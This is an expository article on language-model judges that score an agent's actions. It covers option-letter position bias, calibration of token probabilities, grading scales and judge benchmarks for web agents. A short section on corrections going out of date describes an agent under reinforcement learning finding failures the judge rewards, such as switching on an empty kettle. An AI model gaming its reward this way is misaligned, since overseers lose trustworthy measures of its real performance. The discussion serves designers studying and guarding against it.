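LLaMA-30B looks slightly better than GPT-3.5 Turbo if the right answer is always A, and far worse if it is always D.

The preference could be for the letter A or for the first option. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues grouped questions by the letter of the correct answer, measured the model's accuracy on each group, and took the standard deviation across groups, which is 0 if there is no bias. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 percentage points. Shuffling the labels, for example to B, D, A, C, barely changed it (5.1). Removing the labels and asking the model to write out the chosen option reduced it to 1.0. They conclude that the main cause is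 a preference for certain letters and that preferences for positions are weaker and less regular.

That conclusion is best supported for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the open-weight models, removing the labels also meant switching to length-normalized likelihood, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels. The bias usually fell, but for Llama-2-13B it rose from 7.5 to 9.6. Average accuracy over all 20 models fell by 2.1 points.

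Other labels and instructions did little to help GPT-3.5 Turbo. The standard deviation was 3.8 with numbers, 6.8 with lower-case letters and 8.1 with letters in brackets. Telling the model that the options were in random order and to consider them fairly gave a standard deviation of 6.1.

Models favour different option positions, so the bias has to be measured for each one. According to *SCOPE* (2025), GPT and Llama models tended to choose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the last. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some models avoided D instead of favouring A. In that study, averaging over all four answer positions gave nearly the same result as a single ordinary run, because the right answers were already spread fairly evenly over the letters. An even spread protects a benchmark's total score,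 but it does not remove the errors in the separate rewards an agent receives for each action.

### Results for newer models

The broadest recent replication is by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, who moved the right answer through all four positions on MMLU. The table gives the gap between the best and the worst position, in percentage points:

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Answer after reasoning, no examples |
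|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The corresponding gaps in the 2023 results were 27.0 for LLaMA-30B and 13.3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the problem has shrunk. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to larger models and to reasoning, but their results support reasoning better than model size. Without reasoning, the gap for Qwen3-235B was almost twice that for Qwen3-8B. This matters for rewards because reasoning pushes the letter probabilities towards 0 and 1, so option-letter scores usually come from answers given without it.

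Reasoning was also less reliable in other languages. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese and Qwen3-32B had a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic, even though both models reasoned before answering.

These tests count only the letter the model outputs. If moving an action from A to D lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still picks that action and the test finds no bias, but an agent's reward falls by a third.

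Examples in the prompt can add their own bias, as the result for Qwen3-1.7B suggests. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) used a template that showed only the format of an answer and happened to end in "Answer: C". With this template, Llama-2-70B gave C the highest probability about 85% of the time on opinion questions, compared with 32% when the prompt only asked for a reply that starts with a letter.

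### Averaging over orders

The simplest remedy is to ask again with the options in a different order. Suppose the robot can choose between boiling water in a pan and switching on the kettle, and the model has a preference for A:

| Order | P(A) | P(B) | Score for the pan | Score for the kettle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = pan, B = kettle | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| A = kettle, B = pan | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
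| Average | | | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The pan wins in the first order and the kettle in the second. The average over both orders favours the kettle, and it is the same whichever order comes first. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) gives the condition that P(a, b), the probability of preferring a when a comes first, should equal 1 − P(b, a). The model violates this condition because P(kettle, pan) is 0.80, but 1 − P(pan, kettle) is 0.40.

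With n options there are n! possible orders, so Zheng and colleagues recommend cyclic orders, which move the first option to the end each time. This takes only n calls and pairs every option with every letter once. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, cyclic averaging reduced the standard deviation across letters by 11.2 points, averaged over the 20 models, and raised accuracy by 7.9 points. It also made the scores less extreme.

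Averaging over both orders removes the bias but can't produce a preference that is missing from the model's answers. If A gets 0.99 in both orders, each action averages 0.50, which gives the agent no guidance. Lee and colleagues, who averaged over both orders when labelling pairs of texts, found the bias especially common in their smaller models.

A learning algorithm can exploit any bias that remains. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) reports that when a model trained to compare two responses scored them in only one order, reinforcement learning easily exploited its remaining position bias. The remedy was to subtract the score for the reverse order and keep only the sign of the difference.

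### Dividing out the letter's prior

A cheaper correction estimates the preference for each letter once and then removes it from every score. Zheng and colleagues call their version PriDe. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to two factors:

P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(option with that letter)

The prior is the model's preference for the letter, and the belief is its judgement of the option. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Over a full set of cyclic orders, every letter labels every option once, so the beliefs add up to the same total for each letter. Any difference between the letters' average log-probabilities must then come from the prior:

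prior = softmax(average log-probability of each letter over the orders)

In the example, A has probabilities of 0.60 and 0.80 in the two orders, with a geometric mean of 0.693. B has 0.40 and 0.20, with a geometric mean of 0.283. Dividing each mean by the sum of the two gives priors of 0.71 for A and 0.29 for B. In the first order, the pan's corrected weight is 0.60 / 0.71 = 0.85 and the kettle's is 0.40 / 0.29 = 1.38, so the kettle's score is 1.38 / 2.23 = 0.62. The second order gives the same score. Like domain-conditional PMI, PriDe divides by a prior probability, but it needs one for each letter instead of one for each wording.

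PriDe estimates the prior from a small sample of questions and applies it to the rest. With a sample of 5% and four options, it needs an average of 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 = 1.15 calls per question. On CommonsenseQA, it reduced the standard deviation across letters by 6.9 points and raised accuracy by 1.7 points. That is more than half of cyclic averaging's reduction in bias, but a much smaller share of its gain in accuracy. Cyclic averaging combines several judgements of each question, whereas PriDe mostly changes answers the model was unsure about.

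For an agent that takes millions of steps, the saving may justify the difference. A designer can estimate the prior from a few hundred typical situations before training, then use one call per decision. In the tests, priors transferred fairly well between subjects, though accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different. Zheng and colleagues recommend estimating the prior again after such a change. An agent faces this kind of change when it learns to reach new parts of its environment.

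People who can train the judge could also strengthen its symbol binding, which is its ability to link each option letter to that option's content. *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024) gives the letter token extra weight in the training loss, mainly where the model does not yet assign it a high probability. It also adds training examples that pair letters with the wrong content.

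### When the first letter and the written answer disagree

An option-letter score assumes that the model's reply would begin with a letter. A chat model may begin with "Sure" or refuse to answer, and its probabilities for A, B and C are then the small remainder after a different opening. Wang, Ma and colleagues compared the most probable letter at the first position with the answer that the model went on to write. The prompt told the models to give only a single letter. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, added Gemma 7B. The results on MMLU were:

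| Model | Letter and text disagree (%) | Accuracy of first letter (%) | Accuracy of written answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 51.2 | 52.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8 | 30.2 | 50.8 |

On opinion questions, where refusals were more common, the disagreement for Llama 2 7B reached 66.2%.

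The written answer was generally more robust than the first letter. In *My Answer is C*, reordering the options changed the written answer less than the first letter for five of the six models. *Look at the Text* also tested questions with typing errors and swapped words. For Gemma and the Llama 2 models, the written answer was more stable under every change, while for Mistral 7B the two methods were about equal. For Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, the written answer was less biased than the first letter even when the first letter had been corrected with PriDe.

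Some of this stability is of no use to an agent. Llama 2 7B consistently refused all 895 questions about moral scenarios, so its responses provided no answers to score. Part of the disagreement comes from reading the wrong position, since Gemma usually begins with "Answer:" and gives the letter afterwards. Reading the letter's actual position helped slightly, but the written answer remained more robust.

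These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the disagreement was smallest for those that followed the instruction best. The underlying cause persists, however. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 on school mathematics problems. Forcing it to begin with one of the next 19 most likely tokens hardly changed how often the solution was right. The first token's probability there reflected the model's usual phrasing, which is also a risk for letter scores if the prompt does not fix how the response begins.

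Ending the prompt with "Answer: (", as Wong and colleagues did, makes a letter the natural next token. As with the yes/no score, if the total probability of the listed letters is very low, the scores may be misleading. Using the written answer instead avoids this problem but gives only a choice, so a graded score requires sampling several answers. Zheng and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question to approximate GPT-3.5 Turbo's letter probabilities.

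### Letter probabilities as training labels

*Constitutional AI* made early, large-scale use of letter probabilities in reinforcement learning. The researchers wanted to make a chatbot less harmful without having people label harmful responses. They showed a language model a conversation, two responses labelled (A) and (B), and a question such as which response is less harmful. They drew each question at random from 16 written principles, producing 182,831 comparisons.

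Each comparison became a soft label, the normalized probabilities of the two letters, for example 0.75 and 0.25. A separate preference model learned from these labels to give each response a score, which then served as a reward. As in Lin's method, a standard training loss is lowest when the difference between the two scores equals the log-odds of the label, which is log 3, or about 1.10, for a label of 0.75. A hard label of 1 pushes the difference towards infinity, even if the labelling model was unsure. *Constitutional AI* reports much better results with soft labels than with hard ones when the labelling model answered directly.

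When the model wrote out its reasoning first, its labels were close to 0 or 1, so the developers clamped them to between 0.4 and 0.6. Clamping them to between 0.2 and 0.8 had helped only slightly. The narrower range greatly weakens the labels, since a label of 0.99 corresponds to a score difference of 4.60 and a label of 0.60 to only 0.41.

Soft labels can also be too weak. *RLCD* (2023) used labels from LLaMA-7B, which often gave the two options similar probabilities, and the preference model trained on them could barely distinguish between responses. The researchers therefore also tried hard labels with LLaMA-7B. LLaMA-30B gave probabilities that were much further apart. Whether to keep, soften or sharpen the probabilities depends on the model that produces them.

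### Longer lists and irrelevant options

An agent on a web page may have dozens of possible actions, but Zheng et al. and Robinson et al. both tested lists of two to five options. For longer lists, the number of calls is easier to predict than the accuracy. Averaging over every order of ten actions would take 3,628,800 calls, while cyclic averaging takes ten. Asking a separate yes/no question about each action also takes ten, so option letters no longer save calls when corrected by cyclic averaging. PriDe keeps most of the saving, although its estimate of the prior applies only to lists of the same length.

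Adding an irrelevant option, such as "water the plants", should lower all the other scores by the same proportion and leave their ranking unchanged. This isn't guaranteed, because the model processes the whole list again and may assign different logits to the old options.

*Look at the Text* reports a test in which Wang, Hu and colleagues added "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know" to questions with four options. They took a majority vote over several option orders to reduce the effect of position. For the Llama 2 and Gemma models, adding the options changed the answer indicated by the most probable first letter on up to nearly 70% of questions. The new options received at most 14.2% of a model's answers, so where nearly 70% of answers changed, most changes were from one original option to another. Written answers changed much less often, but for Mistral 7B both kinds of answer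 changed on about a quarter of the questions.

The added options are not completely irrelevant, since a model may sensibly choose "I don't know", and they also introduced new letters. An agent would face both complications whenever its available actions change. If opening a cupboard adds three actions, the score for switching on the kettle may change for reasons unrelated to the kettle. A designer can check for this before training by adding a useless action to some recorded lists and counting how often the top choice changes.

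## Calibration: scores compared with known outcomes

Most tests of calibration use exam questions and mathematics problems with known answers, or texts that people have graded, because there is rarely a record of whether a robot's action was right.

### Token probabilities before and after feedback training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from Anthropic, reports that larger models were well calibrated on many kinds of multiple-choice and true/false questions, as long as the questions were in the right format. For open questions, the researchers asked the model to propose an answer and then took the probability it assigned to that answer being true, which is a form of yes/no score. The calibration of these scores was also encouraging, and the judgements improved when the model saw several of its own answers before judging one of them.

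By 2023, the confidence that the leading chatbots (ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude) wrote out was typically better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the expected calibration error. The tests used trivia questions, science questions and questions that invite common misconceptions.

The likeliest explanation is a difference in training. The chatbots had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which teaches a model to produce the answers that people prefer. Pretraining and reinforcement learning favour different probabilities. Suppose that in some kind of text the right answer is A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and the model gives A a probability of p. In pretraining, its average loss is:

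−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

This is smallest when p is 0.7, so pretraining pushes the probability towards the true frequency. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1. Developers usually add a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original probabilities. The best policy then has:

new log-odds = old log-odds + (difference in expected reward) / β

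The difference here is 0.4, so with β at 0.1, the log-odds rise by 4 and the probability goes from 0.7 to 0.992. By the same formula, 0.6 becomes 0.917 and 0.9 becomes 0.99996. The probabilities are now far too high, but their order hasn't changed. Real feedback also rewards tone and helpfulness, so its effects are less regular.

Sharper token probabilities have less effect on a confidence level that the model writes out. They make the model more likely to write the number that was already most probable, such as 70%, but they don't change which number that is.

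The question format may also have contributed. The favourable 2022 result was for letters and true/false verdicts, which are single tokens. The right answer to an open question can be worded in many ways, and its probability can be split among them.

### Evidence from newer models

If this explanation is right, the token probabilities of tuned models should be too extreme but still rank answers fairly well. *Auditing the Judge* provides a test. In it, instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B solved mathematics problems and then judged their own solutions. All the paper's measures depend only on ranking, so it doesn't report a calibration error, but its figures imply a minimum for that error.

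On MATH, the harder of the two problem sets, about 68% of Llama's yes/no scores were within 0.02 of 0 or 1. If the scores were calibrated, the more likely verdict would be right at least 98% of the time in these cases and at least half the time in the others, or at least 83% overall. But the verdict alone had an AUC of only 0.522. For a two-valued score, the AUC is the average of the share of right solutions that the judge accepts and the share of wrong solutions that it rejects. Since 49.4% of the solutions were wrong, the verdict was right at most 53% of the time.

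The expected calibration error must therefore be at least about 0.30, if no group contains scores both above and below 0.5. The same calculation gives a minimum of 0.14 for Qwen and 0.10 for Gemma on MATH. On the easier school problems in GSM8K, where most solutions were right, the minimum is 0.03 or less for all three models. A little of the error may come from the answer key, which treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers.

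The continuous scores still had AUCs between 0.70 and 0.87, so the pattern fits the explanation. But reinforcement learning does not always harm calibration. *LoVeC* (2026) used it to teach models to add a numerical confidence to each statement in a long answer. The trained models were better calibrated on three sets of questions than older methods that compare several sampled answers, and they were 20 times faster.

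Whether a model learns to state calibrated confidence depends on the reward used in training. The Brier score penalizes a stated confidence of s by (s − 1)² if the answer is right and s² if it is wrong. If the answer is right 70% of the time, the expected penalty is 0.7(s − 1)² + 0.3s², which is smallest at s = 0.7. A reward for correct answers alone does not depend on s, so it gives the model no incentive to state its confidence accurately.

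None of these experiments measures both token probabilities and written confidence on the same questions for one model before and after tuning. The evidence supports the training explanation but doesn't separate the effect of training from that of the question format.

Good calibration on exams also doesn't make option-letter scores usable as chances of success, because the scores add up to 1. That suits an exam question with one right answer, but not a list where two actions each have a 90% chance of leading to tea.

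### Yes/no scores and the model's internal activity

In *Auditing the Judge*, the yes/no score ranked solutions far better than a verdict alone, and the usual limit of 20 reported tokens hardly affected it. The paper's main question is whether the model's internal activity contains information that is missing from the yes/no score.

To find out, the researchers recorded the output of the model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of the text, when the model gives its verdict. They kept the 32 heads that best separated right from wrong solutions in the training data. They then trained a probe, a group of five small neural networks, to predict correctness from these heads' outputs. The table compares the two scores on new problems. The last two columns give the share of all wrong solutions that a reviewer would find by checking the lowest-scoring 5%.

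| Model and problems | Wrong solutions (%) | AUC, yes/no | AUC, probe | Errors found, yes/no (%) | Errors found, probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, GSM8K | 6.1 | 0.848 | 0.879 | 26.3 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 8.1 | 0.873 | 0.858 | 30.8 | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 17.8 | 0.697 | 0.813 | 12.0 | 22.7 |
| Gemma 3, MATH | 18.4 | 0.822 | 0.914 | 20.0 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5, MATH | 27.0 | 0.848 | 0.888 | 15.7 | 17.0 |
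| Llama 3.1, MATH | 49.4 | 0.696 | 0.865 | 8.0 | 10.1 |

The figures in the last row are low partly because 49.4% of the solutions are wrong, so checking 5% of all solutions can find at most 10.1% of the errors. The probe reached that maximum.

For Qwen on GSM8K, the difference between the two AUCs is not statistically significant, yet the probe found many more errors. The AUC averages performance over every possible number of solutions checked, from none to all. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action depends on the top of the ranking, so a good AUC doesn't guarantee good choices.

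The probe needs thousands of solutions with known outcomes, and it did not transfer well. When the researchers trained it on one problem set and tested it on the other, its AUC was 0.04 to 0.27 lower than when they trained it on the target set. The yes/no score, which needs no labels, did better than the transferred probe in five of six cases. The two sets also differed in the models' numerical precision and the maximum solution length, so the change of problems may not be the only cause of the drop. For an agent whose situations change during training, the yes/no score is still the safer default.

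A model's verdict probabilities are not always a strong signal of whether a solution is correct. For Llama on MATH, they reached an AUC of 0.696, while a detector trained on GSM8K using only seven surface features, such as the number of words and digits in the solution, reached 0.771.

### Written grades and the judge they imitate

Known outcomes for written grades are scarce, so researchers usually compare them with grades from people or from a stronger model.

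Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, tested whether a model that has had only pretraining can predict the grades its answers will get. Qwen3-4B-Base saw a few examples, answered open-ended requests, and graded each answer from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 then graded the same answers. The measure of agreement was:

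(1 − average error / 9)²

On the main test set it was 0.63, which implies an average error of at least 1.8 points. On three other sets it ranged from 0.50 to 0.70. GPT-5.4's grade was among the model's five most probable digits 77% of the time, compared with 50% for five digits picked at random.

The base model therefore had some of this ability before being trained for it, although its predictions were noisy and often overconfident. But random guessing is easy to beat. If most grades fall between 5 and 8, a model that always writes 6 will also score well on both measures.

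A short course of training that alternated reinforcement learning with supervised training on only the digits of GPT-5.4's grades improved the predictions. Agreement rose to 0.73 with 160 prompts, while reinforcement learning alone reached 0.68 with about 5,000. Agreement also rose when Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did the grading, so the model hadn't merely learned to match GPT-5.4's grading. But all three graders are language models, and they may share mistakes that the trained model learns to repeat.

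### Favourite digits

Asato and colleagues correct for a model's bias towards certain numbers by asking it for random numbers. They found that this bias varied across their five models. Llama-3.1-8B and Prometheus-7B were biased towards the highest grade, Gemma-2-9B towards both ends of the scale, and Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B usually towards the number 1. The bias also changed with the range of the scale and the task described in the prompt. A correction measured on one grading prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

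The correction made the grades more accurate and improved their order. The average squared error fell from 2.15 to 1.02 for the coherence of summaries and from 3.01 to 1.57 for sentence similarity. But much of the average improvement came from Llama. On sentence similarity, Llama's rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.07 to 0.47, while the average for the other four models rose only from 0.75 to 0.78.

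The correction did little for ratings of helpfulness, where the error had a different source. Most of the models gave most of the texts a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, although people gave more 4s. The models rarely picked 3 as a random number, so the correction raised the probability of a 3 further. Asking for random numbers measures a general preference for certain digits, but not a tendency to grade cautiously.

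The researchers used texts with human grades to choose the strength of the correction, λ, from values up to 1. When they allowed values up to 10, the average rank correlation for summaries fell from 0.38 to 0.31, because the best λ for the texts used to choose it was not the best for new ones.

### The range of the scale

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students and six language models graded the same 150 items on each scale, 25 from each of six datasets. Graders could use fractions, so every scale allowed equally fine distinctions. The table shows how closely the average human and average model grades agreed, measured by the intraclass correlation. This is 1 for identical grades and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if one side consistently gives higher grades.

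| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxic language | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale was best overall and 0–10 worst, but the order differed for chatbot answers. With only 25 items in each set, some of these differences may be due to chance. The type of item mattered much more than the scale.

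The human graders may also explain part of the 0–10 scale's weakness. They agreed with each other least on that scale, even though agreement among the models was highest there. An agent designer with no human grades to match has less reason to avoid it.

The same model could judge the same item differently on different scales, which is a more worrying result for rewards. After the researchers converted all grades to a range from 0 to 1, each model's agreement with itself across the three scales averaged 0.96 for moral choices but only 0.74 for chatbot answers. Mistral-7B's agreement on chatbot answers was 0.48. Changing the scale halfway through a project can therefore change which actions earn the most reward, and rescaling the numbers won't undo it.

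When the judge reasons first, averaging over the digit probabilities helps only a little. In *REAL*, Zhang and colleagues compared the expected score with the grade the judge wrote on four sets of graded texts. Using the expected score raised the average Spearman correlation with people's grades from 0.576 to 0.598 for Prometheus-2-7B and from 0.474 to 0.488 for Qwen3-8B. Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, fell slightly for both, possibly because the expected score separates texts that people graded the same, which common versions of τ penalize.

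### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

If a designer has some actions with known outcomes, a simple formula can correct the scores. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant T. Platt scaling also allows a shift:

corrected log-odds = a × (raw log-odds) + b

Suppose a judge gives the robot's actions one of three scores, each equally often. The success rates come from recorded attempts, and a program chooses T, or a and b, to fit them:

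| Raw score | Raw log-odds | Success rate | Temperature scaling, T = 5 | Platt scaling, a = 0.5, b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 0.88 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The expected calibration error is 0.29 for the raw scores, 0.12 after temperature scaling and 0 after Platt scaling. Temperature scaling can make a judge's scores less extreme, but it never changes a score of 0.50. This judge's scores are also too high overall, which only the shift b in Platt scaling can correct.

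Both formulas are monotone, so a higher raw score always gives a higher corrected score (as long as a is positive). Like temperature scaling, Platt scaling therefore leaves the AUC, the rank correlation and the choice of the best action unchanged. If opening the fridge has a higher raw score than filling the kettle, it will still have the higher score after any monotone correction.

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, confirmed this on a large scale by applying 17 corrections to grades from GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller models on five sets of texts with human grades from 1 to 5. Quantile matching worked best overall. It replaces each grade with the human grade at the same position in the distribution. If 60% of a model's grades are 4 or lower and 60% of the human grades are 3 or lower, a 4 becomes a 3. This reduced the median error by 31%, to 0.53 points. The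 median Spearman correlation with human grades was 0.494 before and after correction.

Quantile matching can give two grades the same corrected value, so it can lose distinctions, but it never reverses them. Three other kinds of correction can change a ranking:

- The correction for favourite digits and the correction for favourite letters change the weight of each token before the program calculates the score.
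- Separate corrections for separate tasks keep the order within each task but can change it between tasks. A 0.9 in the kitchen may become 0.6 while a 0.8 in the laundry becomes 0.7.
- Temperature scaling of option letters keeps the order within a list but not always between lists. With T at 2, a top score of 0.69 in a list of two becomes 0.60, while a top score of 0.79 in a list of three, with the rest split equally, becomes 0.58.

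Calibration needs only a modest amount of labelled data. Subasic and colleagues found that with 200 examples, errors were only 5–6% above the lowest each method reached. More data didn't help when the task was too varied. On BiGGen Bench, where each item has its own grading instructions, no method came close to its accuracy on the other datasets. Subasic and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each task and each judge.

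### Corrections go out of date as the agent learns

A correction describes the actions on which a designer fitted it, and training changes those actions. Bayes' rule shows what can go wrong. For actions with a given score:

odds of success = (overall odds of success) × (share of successes with this score / share of failures with this score)

Suppose that at the start of training half of all attempts succeed, and that 80% of successes and 20% of failures get a high score. The odds after a high score are 1 × 4, so the chance of success is 0.80, and the designer sets the correction to give that value. Two things can then change:

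- The agent improves until 90% of its attempts succeed. The true chance after a high score is now 0.97, so the corrected score is too low. The log-odds have shifted by the same amount for every score, and a new value of b repairs this.
- The agent finds failures that the judge likes, such as switching on an empty kettle, and 60% of failures now get a high score. If half of all attempts still succeed, the true chance is 0.57, but the correction still gives 0.80. Refitting can lower the number, but it can't tell the empty kettle from the full one.

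The second change is more dangerous because reinforcement learning searches for high scores. To account for such drift, the training method in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* retrains the self-grades after every round of reinforcement learning, since grades learned earlier would describe answers that the model no longer gives. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reports a related weakness in models trained to predict whether they know an answer. They could partly do so on new kinds of task, but their calibration was worse.

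A designer can check for drift by periodically labelling a fresh sample of the current agent's attempts and comparing the success rate at each score with the corrected value. If the AUC has also fallen, the judge needs a better prompt or model, because a new correction won't restore the ranking.

### Likelihood is not a chance of success

The length-normalized likelihood is not a probability of success. In the tea example, the token probabilities of "switch on the electric kettle" have a geometric mean of 0.396, but this doesn't mean the action works 40% of the time.

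Platt scaling could in principle convert the likelihood into a chance of success, with the average log-probability in place of the log-odds. But one action can be worded in several ways. In the earlier example, "boil water" had an average log-probability of −1.15, which would rise to −0.80 if its name had an extra, predictable token. With a and b both at 2, the estimated chance of success is 42% for the first wording and 60% for the second, although the robot does the same thing. Any formula that increases with the average log-probability would also give the two wordings different estimates. Avoiding this would require a separate value of b for each action, and therefore recorded outcomes for each action.

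Direct evidence on such a conversion is lacking. The 17 corrections that Subasic and colleagues compared all start from a judge's grades. *Auditing the Judge* lists the likelihood of the model's solution as one of the inputs that a fairer comparison with its probe should include, but does not test it. Until someone tests it, a designer who needs a probability of success should get it from a yes/no question about the outcome and check the answers against recorded attempts.

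## Ranking actions: tests on recorded behaviour of web agents and robots

Researchers can test how well a language-model judge ranks actions without training an agent. They record people or robots doing a task, have the model score the recorded behaviour, and compare the scores with known facts, such as which action an expert took.

The early paper *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' verdicts with a person's on 256 recorded moves in a simple dungeon game. Each verdict was either true or false, so it could not rank one useful move above another.

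### One expert action and four wrong ones

*Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on 776 steps from 220 web tasks. At each step, the judge scores five actions, one taken by a human expert and four proposed by language models. The researchers used rules and a manual check to remove proposals that would also have worked. For example, an agent can click on a search box before filling it in, or fill it in directly. A judge that guesses at random ranks the expert's action first 20% of the time.

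The researchers also trained a judge for this purpose, called Web-Shepherd, in versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. It works from a checklist of subgoals for the task. For each proposed action, it writes a short assessment and labels every item on the checklist "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". The score is:

score = average over all items of (P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress))

Suppose the checklist for making tea is "fill the kettle", "boil the water" and "serve the tea", and the robot proposes to switch on the full kettle. If P(Yes) for the three items is 0.96, 0.10 and 0.01, and P(In Progress) is 0.02, 0.80 and 0.04, the items score 0.97, 0.50 and 0.03, and the action scores their average, 0.50. As with other yes/no scores, the software groups related tokens, so "Done" and "Completed" count as "Yes".

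The table gives each judge's top-1 accuracy in percent, averaged over the four parts of the test. The general models wrote their scores as text, and the researchers averaged five replies. Without a checklist, these models graded each action from 1 to 5.

| Judge | Without checklist | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 26 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 39 |
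| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 33 |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | – | 81 |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | – | 86 |

Without a checklist, GPT-4o-mini did worse than random guessing. Ties may be one reason, if the test counts a tie for first place as a miss. GPT-4o-mini may also have rated some of the wrong actions highly because it had proposed them itself.

The reference checklists supplied with the test helped every general model. When the judges had to write their own, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 51% to 36% and the larger Web-Shepherd's from 86% to 82%. Removing the middle label, "In Progress", also lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with a checklist from 41% to 34%.

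Even a model that ranks actions accurately at single steps often makes an error somewhere in a task. The larger Web-Shepherd ranked the expert's action first at every step in 64% of tasks, compared with 10% for GPT-4o.

### The same judge with and without token probabilities

The large gap between Web-Shepherd and the general models is mostly uninformative about scoring methods, because Web-Shepherd had special training as well as a different way of calculating its score. But Kim and colleagues also calculated Web-Shepherd's own scores in four ways:

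| Score | Top-1 accuracy, 3B (%) | Top-1 accuracy, 8B (%) | Whole tasks right, 3B (%) | Whole tasks right, 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from one reply | 60.7 | 67.4 | 12.2 | 14.8 |
| Probabilities from one reply | 77.0 | 79.2 | 43.1 | 48.2 |
| Average labels from five replies | 75.2 | 82.9 | 29.5 | 51.6 |
| Average probabilities from five replies | 81.2 | 86.1 | 51.4 | 63.7 |

With a single reply, using the probabilities instead of the labels raised top-1 accuracy by 16 points for the smaller model and 12 for the larger one. Both scores used the same model, prompt and actions, and the model's most likely reply, so the difference comes from how the score was calculated.

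Ties are a likely cause. With four checklist items and three possible labels, the labels alone can produce only nine different scores, so some of the five actions will often tie. Even probabilities close to 0 or 1 can break these ties.

Sampling several replies also breaks ties. Averaging five sets of labels did slightly worse than using one set of probabilities for the smaller model and slightly better for the larger one, but it took five times as many replies. Combining the two methods worked best for both models.

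### From a ranking to a finished task

Kim and colleagues then let judges choose actions on working copies of websites, in a set of 165 tasks called WebArena-lite. At each step, GPT-4o-mini proposed up to five actions and the agent took the one the judge scored highest. Without a judge, the agent completed 23.6% of the tasks. With GPT-4o-mini also acting as the judge, it completed 15.8% without a checklist and 24.2% with one. With the two versions of Web-Shepherd as judges, it completed 32.1% and 34.5%.

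A weak judge can be worse than none. When the stronger GPT-4o proposed the actions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge lowered the success rate from 31.5% to 26.7%, while the larger Web-Shepherd raised it to 39.4%. If several actions tied for first place, the agent took the one it had proposed most often, which is safer than following a wrong ranking.

Some of Web-Shepherd's mistakes came from looking only one step ahead. In one case, it gave a low score to scrolling down, although this would have revealed the save button. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) addresses this by adding a predicted next page to the judge's prompt. This improved the ranking of actions on a later test with the same design.

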